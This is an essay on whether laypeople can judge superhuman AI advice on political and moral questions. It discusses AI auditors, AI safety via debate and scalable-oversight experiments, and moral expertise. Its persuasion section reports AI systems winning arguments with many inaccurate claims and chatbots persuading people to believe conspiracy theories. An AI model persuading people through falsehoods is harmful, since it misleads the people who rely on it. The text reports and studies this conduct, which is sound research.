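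Other choices offer laypeople no such help. Whether several of the ten studies held up depended on how the researchers had grouped their observations when calculating the margin of error. The agents ran 1,755 versions of the analyses in total, which few people would read. A reader who accepts the result is trusting the agent that decided which versions were valid. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a similar audit of finance papers, acknowledges this weakness. Its authors used a single AI auditor and ran it once per paper, so they don't know whether another would have given the same ratings. They also couldn't tell whether the models had found problems themselves or remembered them from published critiques.

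Using more AI auditors helps less than it seems to, because AI models often make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's analyses and between 26% and 48% of those by the other models. Sonnet may simply have been the best analyst, but the auditor may also have been lenient towards methods it would have chosen itself. Gao and Xiao found that written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the disagreement among their 150 analysts. The analysts largely converged after reading the five top-rated reports, but mostly by imitating them, so their agreement was poor evidence that the reports were right.

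Cheap auditors help most when they find something that other people can confirm, such as four missing teams, a misread tax rule or a change of baseline. Such problems may be easy to check even when finding them takes great skill. When auditors disagree about which statistical method is appropriate, laypeople again have to choose between experts. It would help if each party could hire its own auditor, preferably one built by a different company, and had to publish what it found. If an auditor working for a bill's opponents found no serious problem with an estimate that favoured the bill, that would be better evidence than approval from neutral auditors.

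Even an estimate that survived such an audit would not demonstrate *superhuman* competence, because a careful human analyst's work could survive it too.

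## Judging by arguments instead of results

In mathematics, people who can't follow an argument can still have excellent reasons to accept it. In December 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for decades. The conjecture was that any space that can be matched continuously to the standard four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly. Very few people can understand the papers that refute it.

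They don't have to, because the release includes a proof in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks each step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that a public build accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms and skips no steps. The checker has no built-in knowledge of topology, its code is public, and anyone can run it.

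A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of a different statement. However, the statement is far shorter than the proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, treats this check as a separate question. The Lean proof also establishes only that one counterexample exists, which refutes the conjecture but doesn't prove the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

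A proof that passes a proof checker is about as good as a demonstration can get. A false theorem would pass only if the checker had a bug or the theorem was misstated, so passing is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. The motives of the system and its owner don't matter, whereas a forecaster with a perfect record might still lie about the next question.

### Why politics has no proof checker

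Suppose someone argues that a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of poor workers and put few of them out of work, that it would therefore make the poor better off, and that the government should do whatever makes the poor better off. A programmer could write this in Lean and confirm that the premises imply the government should raise the minimum wage. Mathematicians rarely dispute Lean's axioms, but opponents of a higher minimum wage would reject the premise about jobs or the one about what governments should do, so the proof would not persuade them.

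The terms are also vague. It is unclear how many lost jobs count as "few", or whether the poor are better off if nine workers get a raise and another loses their job. The programmer could define the terms precisely, but then people would argue about the definitions.

Most political inferences are also only probable. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). New facts can weaken a political argument, whereas they can't make a valid proof invalid. For example, learning that restaurants are about to replace their cashiers with machines would weaken the case for the wage rise. Someone judging a political argument therefore has to know which relevant facts it leaves out, and laypeople usually don't. A program can check parts of the argument, such as the arithmetic in a published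 policy model, but not the whole.

### Letting two AI systems argue

A second AI system might point out what the first one left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The systems then raise points the judge didn't need to think of. The first says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

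The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. There is some reason to believe this, because an argument with a hundred steps is sound only if every step is, so a critic can refute it by finding one that fails.

For example, suppose one debater says that a candidate won 600,000 of a million ballots, when the true number is 590,000. The judge has no time to count them. The opponent asks how many of the candidate's votes are in each half of the pile. The two answers must add up to 600,000, so at least one is false, and the opponent asks the same question about that half. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single ballot, which the judge can look at. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

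They also use complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, to show how hard a question a weak judge could decide. They model the judge as a program H whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

- Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P.
- If a debater supplies an answer x for H to check, H can handle the class NP. The question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x).
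- If an opponent can reply with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that survives every reply, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).
- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, H can handle all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, so a limited judge could in principle get correct answers to questions far beyond its own ability. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that every dispute ends in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy. They worry that people may favour whatever they already believed, and that arguments combining many weak pieces of evidence are hard to judge. Most political arguments combine evidence in this way. A dispute about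 whether a wage rise caused someone to lose a job, for example, doesn't end in something the judge can check.

Their first experiment used a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start. Political advocates have the same advantage, because they are free to drop a failing argument and try another.

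### What happened when people judged AI debates

The main experiments compare debate with questioning a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and 68 human judges, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about science and technology, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each cell in the table gives the judges' accuracy without help and then with it.

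| Experiment | Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate beat the single adviser every time, but the impressive figures come from the stories. There, a tool marked every quotation that appeared in the text, which gave the judges something like a small proof checker. Debate has done less well without hidden information. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which debate did not consistently beat judges answering alone. In their own experiment, judges who read a debate were only slightly more accurate than chance. Group votes weighted by confidence did better, at 65.3%, and discussing the question after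 the debate did not improve accuracy.

The single adviser's results are worrying because most people use AI this way. In the COVID experiment, judges who had the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the adviser argued against it. When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate if they heard a debate but less accurate if they heard only one adviser, since nobody was there to object when the adviser was wrong.

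Using another AI system as the judge doesn't reliably help. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance. The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four ways of supervising a stronger system. Debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved, which is discouraging for supervising a superhuman one.

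Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. One debater was therefore right, whereas in politics both may be partly right, or nobody may ever find out which one was. The debaters in these three experiments were also copies of the same model, so a win was evidence that an answer was correct, not that one debater knew more.

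### Persuasive without being right

People seldom hear political arguments in a format designed to expose mistakes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models, all now old, argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. A conversation of about nine minutes moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the assigned position on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.

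The most persuasive tactic was to present a lot of facts and evidence, but many of the claims were wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use this tactic, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. They were apparently a by-product of making so many claims.

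AI systems have since overtaken the best human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI systems by 12.9, but the advantage disappeared when an AI system had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. Participants could hardly tell when they were being told falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims correlated only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The AI systems' effect fell to 1.9 points after five to ten months, but an election campaign doesn't need to persuade anyone for that long.

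These systems have demonstrated a superhuman ability to persuade. They moved people towards whichever position the researchers assigned, so a listener who is convinced has learned little about whether the position is right.

Experience with an adviser helps people judge whether to trust it only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant. If they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People could not work out which assistant to trust from the conversations alone, but they could when they also had even a very short track record.

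Showing the model's reasoning may make matters worse. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model displays its "thinking" step by step, people credit it with superior knowledge and assume that competence at one task extends to others. This is plausible, but they support it with theory and examples and did not run an experiment to measure the effect. The displayed steps also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

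The most encouraging evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with a chatbot that answered with facts and evidence. The effect was still there two months later. So factual argument can change minds even on subjects where people seem immovable. But the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and others, reported that chatbots can also persuade people to believe such theories. Together, the studies suggest that an honest AI system could argue people out of their mistakes, but not that people could tell it from a dishonest one.

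### When winning is evidence of knowing more

A win is evidence for a position only if the debater would have been less likely to win with the opposite one. Researchers can measure this by assigning sides at random on questions whose answers they know. Suppose an AI system wins 90% of its debates when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. A win then raises an even chance that it is right to only about 53%. If it won only 30% of its debates when wrong, a win would raise that chance to 75%. A layperson can't estimate these win rates by listening to a debate, however carefully. They have to rely on tests of the debate format on questions with known answers, and assume that it works as well on questions whose answers nobody knows.

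A debate can show that the *system* knows more than its opponent only if its terms are also fair. Both sides need the same time and word limit, and questions whose answers neither could look up beforehand. If the system kept winning when it was right and conceding when it was wrong, that would be good evidence of knowledge, whereas winning whichever side it argued would be evidence of skill at arguing. The opponent also has to be good enough to find the system's mistakes. Economists who failed to refute a superhuman system might have missed an error, and a rival AI system might make the same error.

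A debate is most useful when it narrows a large dispute to a small point that people can check, such as whether a debater has described a study's findings accurately. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the AI systems work together to find such points instead of competing. In the minimum wage dispute, they might trace much of the disagreement to one estimate of job losses. A layperson could then check how well the source of that estimate had predicted the effects of earlier wage rises. If the systems disagreed only about whether the raises were worth the lost jobs, the layperson would have no factual claim left to check.

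## Political disagreements that no outcome settles

Suppose two legislators agree about everything a higher minimum wage would do, including how many people would get a raise, how many would lose their jobs and who those people would be. One votes for the increase and the other against it. A better forecast wouldn't change either vote, because they disagree only about whether the increase is worth it.

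A question is evaluative if people could agree on all the facts, including what would happen under each alternative, and still give different answers without contradicting themselves. Observed outcomes often can't settle causal questions either, but knowing what would happen under each alternative would settle them. If we could replay a country's history with and without a wage rise, as researchers can in Freeciv, we would learn how many jobs the rise eliminated, but not whether the higher wages were worth the lost jobs. Evaluative questions may still have correct answers, as Estlund grants, but no event will reveal those answers to people who disagree about the standards for judging them.

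Some questions that use words like "best" or "fair" are factual. "What is the best way to reduce unemployment?" is a question about cause and effect if everyone has agreed to judge policies only by the unemployment rate two years later. "Do most voters think the wage rise is fair?" is a question that a poll can answer.

### Hard cases

Words such as "fair", "harm" and "security" both describe and judge. Suppose a new police power would reduce burglaries but lead to more wrongful arrests. Whether it would make people more secure depends partly on whether "security" includes protection from the police. Replacing such a word with things that observers can count, in this case burglaries and arrests, often helps. Any remaining dispute is about values. "Harm" is harder to replace this way. A teenager who can't find work because of a wage rise may stay in school and earn more later. Observers can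 measure the earnings, but they may disagree about whether someone who wanted a job and ended up richer without it was harmed.

How much weight to give future people is partly a factual question. Suppose a policy would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. If each year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by 1%, the policy is worth about $370 billion today. At 5% a year, it is worth less than $8 billion. One reason to discount future benefits is that people in 100 years may be much richer, which is a prediction. Another is the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later, and no outcome could confirm or refute that view.

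Forecasts of risk also leave some disagreements unsettled. A power plant whose pollution will certainly kill ten people has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million, but many people would strongly prefer one plant to the other.

People also disagree about whose interests count. Suppose everyone accepted that admitting more foreign workers would raise the newcomers' incomes by $10 billion a year and lower current residents' incomes by $1 billion. The policy would produce a net gain of $9 billion a year if the newcomers count equally, but a loss of $1 billion if only current residents count.

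The minimum wage involves several of these disputes at once. If CBO's middle estimate for a $15 minimum wage were exactly right, about 13 workers would get a raise for each one who lost a job. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might still oppose the increase because most of the people who lost their jobs would be the least skilled workers. Others might think a government is more to blame for jobs it eliminates than for low pay it fails to raise. And someone who believes employers and workers should be free to agree on any wage would oppose the increase even if nobody lost a job.

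### Why a score for policies needs disputed weights

These disputes would remain even if researchers scored policies as they score forecasts, to check whether an AI system's policies did better than those of human governments. A policy has several effects, and a single score has to weigh them against one another.

Suppose a large wage rise would increase the total pay of low-paid workers by $30 billion a year and eliminate 1 million jobs, while a small rise would increase their pay by $10 billion and eliminate 200,000 jobs. A simple score is

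S = G − wJ

where G is the extra pay, J is the number of lost jobs and w is the amount of extra pay for other workers that would make up for one lost job.

| Weight on a lost job | Score of the large rise | Score of the small rise |
|---|---|---|
| w = $10,000 | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| w = $40,000 | −$10 billion | $2 billion |

The large rise is better if w is below $25,000, and the small rise is better if w is higher. A perfect forecaster could supply G and J, along with some facts that bear on w, such as how long people who lose their jobs stay unemployed. But two people who accepted all these facts could still choose different values of w.

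Adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars without weights is also a choice of weights, since it treats a dollar for a billionaire as equal to a dollar for a cleaner. A government could poll voters and use their average value of w, but people who might lose their jobs could object that their answers should count for more. Hanson accepts this limit in his proposal to choose policies by betting, and leaves the definition of national welfare to elected representatives.

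### How much of politics is like this

The economist Milton Friedman thought that differences in values explained little of the conflict over economic policy. The Cato Institute's *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage* recounts his 1953 argument that supporters and opponents of minimum wages both wanted everyone to earn a living wage, and disagreed mainly about whether a legal minimum would achieve this. He believed that progress in economics could in principle eliminate such disagreements. If he was right, a superhuman forecaster could settle many political disagreements.

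In two surveys of economists, respondents' positions on policy were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates of quantities such as how many teenagers a higher minimum wage would put out of work. The surveys, reported in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997), drew 134 replies from specialists in labour economics and public finance at 40 leading American universities. The questions about values covered matters such as equality and individual responsibility. Only one of the 13 policy proposals, a higher gasoline tax, had at least three quarters of the respondents on the same side.

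This result is weaker than it looks because, as Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge, their questions about values could also be described as questions about general policy preferences. An economist who favours redistribution in general will probably favour a particular redistributive policy, even if that general preference came from a factual belief about how redistribution works.

For *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva asked representative samples of Americans what they believed about the effects and fairness of taxes, and estimated how much each belief contributed to the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views on income tax policy.

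| Difference between Republicans and Democrats | Share of the gap in policy views |
|---|---|
| Republicans trust the government less | 23% |
| They are less likely to see inequality as a serious problem | 21% |
| They are more likely to think high earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% |
| They are more likely to think tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone | 8% |
| They are more likely to think higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% |
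| Unexplained | 18% |

The two beliefs about economic effects account for only 15% of the gap, although the parties disagree sharply about them. 52% of Republicans but only 15% of Democrats thought that higher taxes on high earners would hurt the economy. The other 85% is not all due to values. The belief that high earners are entitled to their income is clearly a value judgment, but people may distrust the government because they think it wastes money, which an audit could confirm or refute. The measure of concern about inequality also combines how unequal people think the country is with how much they mind. And the estimates are correlations, so some people may have chosen a party first and found reasons for its tax policy later.

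Stantcheva also tested short videos in an experiment. One explained how taxes can discourage work and other economic activity. It raised by 14 percentage points the share of people who thought that higher taxes on high earners would hurt the economy, but had no significant effect on their views about tax policy. Another video explained how unequal incomes are and how taxes can reduce the inequality. It increased support for progressive taxes by about 23% of the gap between the parties. The experiment suggests that people care more about who gains and loses than about the effect on the economy as a whole. It doesn't show that they ignore facts, because the second video also contained facts. The first video gave no figures for the economic damage, so a precise forecast from a trusted source might have had more effect.

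### Would better forecasts shrink the disagreement?

Some disputes that seem to be about values rest partly on factual mistakes. Opponents of the estate tax, which applies to what people leave when they die, often say it is unfair to parents who saved for their children, but many Americans don't realise how few families pay it. Stantcheva cites an earlier experiment in which support rose sharply after people learned that only about one household in 1,000 paid the tax. Beliefs about fairness may also depend on beliefs about causes. In her income tax survey, 78% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans thought that people were rich because they had more advantages than others, not because they worked harder. Better research on how people become rich might narrow that gap and the related gap in views about taxing them.

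Better causal knowledge could also make some value disputes irrelevant. In the wage example, a third plan that raised pay by $35 billion and eliminated only 200,000 jobs would beat both the others at any positive value of w. If a superhuman system could find such plans, people with very different weights could all accept them. But most new plans have drawbacks. A tax credit for low earners might eliminate no jobs, but taxpayers would have to pay for it, and people would disagree about how to weigh the taxpayers' losses.

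Factual mistakes may also be harder to correct if values help cause them. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked Americans factual questions about six subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Participants who were first asked about their moral views on these subjects held factual beliefs closer to those typical of their political side, though they had received no new information. Some people may therefore accept a correction but return to their old belief the next time a moral argument comes up.

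Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much political conflict would remain if people agreed on the facts. The best-known evidence of a moral divide between left and right comes largely from one questionnaire, which Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez consider seriously limited in *Estimating moral disagreement in American politics* (2025). In June 2026, Noray, Noray and Zhu registered an experiment, *Political Polarization*, on whether Americans disagree mainly about values or about what policies would do, and whether they misjudge their opponents' values. The answer probably differs between issues. Learning a single fact changed many people's minds about the estate tax, but people who agree on every fact about foetal development still disagree about abortion.

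### Cognitive islands

No outcome can test an answer to an evaluative question, so the argument that superhuman AI competence can be demonstrated to laypeople works for such questions only if skill at forecasting carries over to them.

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains how people can come to trust experts in a field they can't test. Laypeople can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics, so laypeople have some reason to trust particle physicists even though they can't judge the physics themselves. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this *indirect calibration*. A *cognitive island* is a field that outsiders can't test either directly or through another field, so only someone who already has expertise in it can recognise an expert. Nguyen thinks that morality and art are probably islands and suspects that macroeconomics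 may be close to one.

When no outcome can show who is right, people have to use their own judgement to choose advisers. Someone with fairly good judgement can benefit, for example by noticing that a friend keeps raising considerations they had missed and later recognise as important. But someone with badly mistaken views will tend to choose advisers who make those views worse, which Nguyen calls a *runaway echo chamber*. This can happen even to careful and honest people. A divided public also can't use experts to settle its disputes, because each side chooses its experts by its own judgement. For example, libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist but trust different economists. If several AI systems gave different political advice, each camp might similarly decide that the one it agreed with was the wisest.

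Skill at forecasting could be evidence of good political judgement. A recommendation combines predictions with judgements about how much each outcome matters, so an adviser who predicts badly will often give bad advice, even if its values are admirable. Good forecasters also have habits that seem useful for moral questions, such as looking for evidence against their own views. If values tend to distort factual beliefs, as Barron and colleagues found, an adviser with an accurate record on politically charged questions has probably resisted that distortion.

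However, forecasters don't need to know what is good to predict what will happen. Reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers use the physics to build them, so serious errors in it could make the reactors fail. Suppose two AI systems make identical forecasts, but one values avoiding a lost job at $10,000 and the other at $40,000. The first recommends the large wage rise and the second the small one. Because their track records are the same, the record has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 as evidence about which system has the better weights. Nguyen similarly doubts that any non-moral field depends on the results of moral judgement.

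The argument from good habits doesn't solve this problem. Researchers could test whether good forecasters also have good moral judgement only if they could already identify people with good moral judgement. The inference from good forecasting to good moral judgement seems even weaker for a machine, because a developer could change the weight it gives to job losses without changing any of its forecasts. A long forecasting record can rule out advisers who don't understand what policies do, but it can't rule out an adviser who understands them very well and serves a tyrant.

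### Describing the options and leaving the choice to voters

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander proposes a division of labour that wouldn't require laypeople to trust a machine's values. He thinks an AI system asked how to vote in a presidential election should describe what the world might look like under JD Vance and under Gavin Newsom, then discuss with the voter which world is better, rather than name a candidate. If one world included a recession and the other a boom, that might be decisive.

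This would let voters use the system's demonstrable skill while deciding for themselves how much each outcome matters. In the wage example, the system could report that the large rise is better for anyone who values avoiding one lost job at less than $25,000 in extra pay for other workers. Voters would still have to choose a figure, but they would know which facts their choice depended on.

The proposal relies on long-range causal forecasts, which nobody has tested well. Alexander doubts that systems tested on short-term questions would beat the smartest people a reader already trusts at predicting, say, the effects of mass immigration over several decades. When he asked two AI systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which his movement supports, they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that they probably weren't good at this kind of question, though he admitted that this looked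 bad.

Another objection is that choosing which outcomes to describe is itself a value judgement. A system could make thousands of accurate predictions about each candidate, but a voter might read only ten. In the minimum wage debate, a list of effects on wages, poverty and inequality favours one side, while a list of effects on prices, business closures and teenage unemployment favours the other. Stantcheva's videos suggest that the choice matters a great deal, since the video about redistribution changed people's views on tax policy and the video about economic costs didn't. A third video, which combined the two and told viewers to balance them, still increased support for progressive taxes by about 18% of the gap between the parties.

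Voters could reduce this influence by asking their own questions, or the competing parties could each choose half of the outcomes. Neither method would cover effects that no voter or party had thought of, and a system that understood politics better than any human would presumably know of many. The system would have to judge which of these effects the voter would care about. A rival system could search for important omissions. Voters could benefit from this without being experts, because people can often tell whether a fact matters to them once they hear it.

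## Whether there are moral experts and how outsiders could tell

A voter who doesn't want to decide how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth might hope to leave that to someone with better moral judgement. This hope depends on three claims. The first is that some people or machines judge moral questions more reliably than others, which is how Lohmar defines moral expertise. The second is that outsiders could identify them, and the third is that outsiders should then accept their answers. Each claim could be true even if the next is false. Cholbi (2018) points out in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that someone could have far more moral knowledge than others and still give advice that they have no good reason to trust.

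### Whether anyone is better at moral questions

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for moral expertise in 1972, in *Moral Experts*. Someone deciding whether it is right to eat meat needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and whether giving up meat would leave more food for people. They must pick out the relevant facts, combine them with their moral views and allow for their fondness for meat. Because this is difficult, Singer concludes that people with plenty of time, and with practice in moral argument, should reach soundly based conclusions more often than people with neither.

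An AI system could have more time, information and practice than any philosopher. But Singer's procedure starts from the moral views a person already holds. Someone convinced that animal pain doesn't matter could read about farms for ten years and not change their mind. Singer's argument makes it likely that some people are better at working out what their values imply, but not that their values are better.

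Some philosophers deny that there are moral truths. A. J. Ayer, whom Singer discusses in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), held that moral judgements express attitudes and so can't be true or false. If he was right, nobody can be an expert on moral truth, though an AI system could still be superhuman at finding contradictions and factual mistakes in people's moral views. Singer replies that few philosophers accept the crude version of Ayer's theory, on which anyone's moral views are as good as anyone else's, but that doesn't prove it false. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) mentions a further worry, that even if there were moral facts, we would have no way to discover them.

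Gilbert Ryle doubted moral expertise for a different reason. He thought that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it, and that being honest doesn't make someone an expert at anything. Singer answers that caring is enough only in simple cases. If a rich man overpays you by mistake, you may care about both honesty and famine relief and still not know whether to return the money or donate it.

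If time and practice improve moral judgement, professional ethicists should have some advantage. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has looked for one. In 2009 he reported that academic libraries were missing a larger share of their ethics books than of comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Among recent, specialised books, which mostly professors and advanced students borrow, ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing. He and Joshua Rust later surveyed about 570 American professors. Of the ethicists, 60% thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly lower than the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

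Someone who behaves badly can have good moral judgement, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about smoking. But Leibowitz argues that facts about a person's life can be indirect evidence about their arguments, and defends students who ask whether Singer gives to famine relief. If someone who understands an argument perfectly can't live by it, perhaps its conclusion is too demanding, or perhaps the person is weak-willed.

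In 2015 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested judgement more directly by giving philosophers and other academics moral puzzles whose wording or order varied. One puzzle described the same policy either as saving some people or as letting the rest die. The philosophers' answers shifted as much as the other academics' did, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues. If a puzzle has a right answer, people whose answer depends on the wording must be wrong under one of the wordings. The experiment used only a few artificial puzzles, and some ethicists may be much better than their profession as a whole. But a layperson shouldn't treat a post in moral philosophy as a sign of reliable moral judgement.

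### The recognition problem

Suppose that moral experts do exist. The argument that outsiders can't identify them runs as follows.

1. Laypeople have good reason to trust a moral expert only if they have evidence that the expert is right more often than they are.
2. They can't get this evidence by checking the expert's answers against the right ones, because if they knew the right answers, they wouldn't need the expert.
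3. In other fields, an independent check takes the place of this knowledge.
4. Morality has no independent check.

Therefore, laypeople can't have good reason to trust a moral expert.

The second premise is the core of what Cholbi, in a 2007 paper, called the *credentials problem*. It is too strong, because laypeople know the answers to many moral questions. Cholbi himself thinks nearly everyone knows there is something wrong with breaking promises or hurting people. Laypeople could therefore test an adviser on easy questions. This could expose terrible moral judgment, but passing would give them little reason to trust the adviser on hard questions, because almost everybody passes. If 99% of moral experts and 97% of other people condemn robbing a stranger at gunpoint, an adviser who condemns it has given evidence of expertise with a likelihood ratio of only 99/97, or about 1.02.

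In later work, Cholbi argues that moral experts must know the correct moral theory and use it to support their advice. If that theory is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results for everyone, then only utilitarians can be experts. An outsider would therefore have to settle a dispute that has divided philosophers for centuries before choosing an adviser.

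The third and fourth premises come from a contrast that the philosopher Sarah McGrath draws between moral judgement and weather forecasting. People who know no meteorology can look out of the window to see whether it rained, but nobody can check whether a war was just in this way. A moral judgement can be compared only with other moral judgements, which is why morality may be a cognitive island. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath treats doubts about moral experts as a puzzle for philosophers who believe in moral facts. If such facts exist, one would expect some people to know more of them than others, and the rest of us to consult those people as readily as we consult meteorologists.

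The lack of a check also counts against the layperson's own moral judgement. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) disputes what he takes McGrath to imply, that he can't regard his own moral judgement as more credible than that of the people who disagree with him. If McGrath is right, a citizen who rejects an AI system's moral advice has no better evidence of their own reliability than the system has of its reliability.

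Developers who train a system to copy a recognised moral expert still have to choose the expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, which learned from one medical ethicist's answers how to balance four duties, such as doing good and respecting a patient's choices. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Even a perfect copy would be only as reliable as the ethicist it learned from.

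### Four possible tests

One of several proposed substitutes for the missing check is consistency. Singer says that much of his work consists of arguing that common moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who fail to save distant children at a similar cost. Singer admits that pointing this out only offers a choice, since someone could restore consistency by giving more to charity or by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown.

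A test of consistency assumes very little about morality, but it can only rule advisers out, since a fanatic may be perfectly consistent. It would still be useful for AI systems, because a tester could ask them thousands of questions in several wordings. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* covers a study in which language models favoured inaction even more than people do. The models also tended to favour one answer, "yes" or "no", in a way that people did not. A model that tends to say "no" may advise against both telling a secret and keeping it. A layperson can spot that contradiction without knowing whether to tell the secret.

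Outsiders can also partly check for *freedom from factual error and bias*. For example, anyone can check an adviser's claim about how many families pay the estate tax. To look for political bias, a tester could describe the same conduct by a politician twice, changing only the party. This test assumes that the party is morally irrelevant, which most people would accept. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares models with the general public on separate parts of moral competence, including noticing morally relevant features, weighing them and asking for missing information. Outsiders could judge fairly well whether an adviser had overlooked something. They most need help with the weighing, but a search for errors and omissions doesn't test how well an adviser does it.

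A more ambitious test is whether someone held a correct moral view before it was widely accepted. In 1737 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, published a book condemning slaveholders, and his fellow Quakers disowned him. Nearly everyone now thinks he was right. His case looks like Goldman's example of a predicted eclipse, which laypeople could check only later.

The test is valid only if later opinion is correct. This is not a problem for slavery, because practically nobody disputes that it was wrong, but it is a problem for questions that still divide people. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in an unpublished essay that sex between men should not be a crime. People will count this as a success or a failure depending on whether they agree with him.

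Selection is another difficulty, because many people in the 18th century condemned many things, and we remember those who turned out to agree with us. Quakers condemned dancing and the theatre as well as slavery. Someone who condemned every popular practice would have been right about slavery and everything else that later generations came to reject. A fair score would have to cover all of a person's moral judgements, including the condemnations that nobody now shares.

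An influential adviser could also pass the test by changing what later generations think. Singer cites James Jasper and Dorothy Nelkin, historians of the animal rights movement, who wrote that philosophers served as its "midwives". If everyone is vegetarian in 2200, that may be because Singer saw the truth early or because he wrote a persuasive book. AI systems are already more persuasive than the best human debaters, so future agreement with them would be even harder to interpret.

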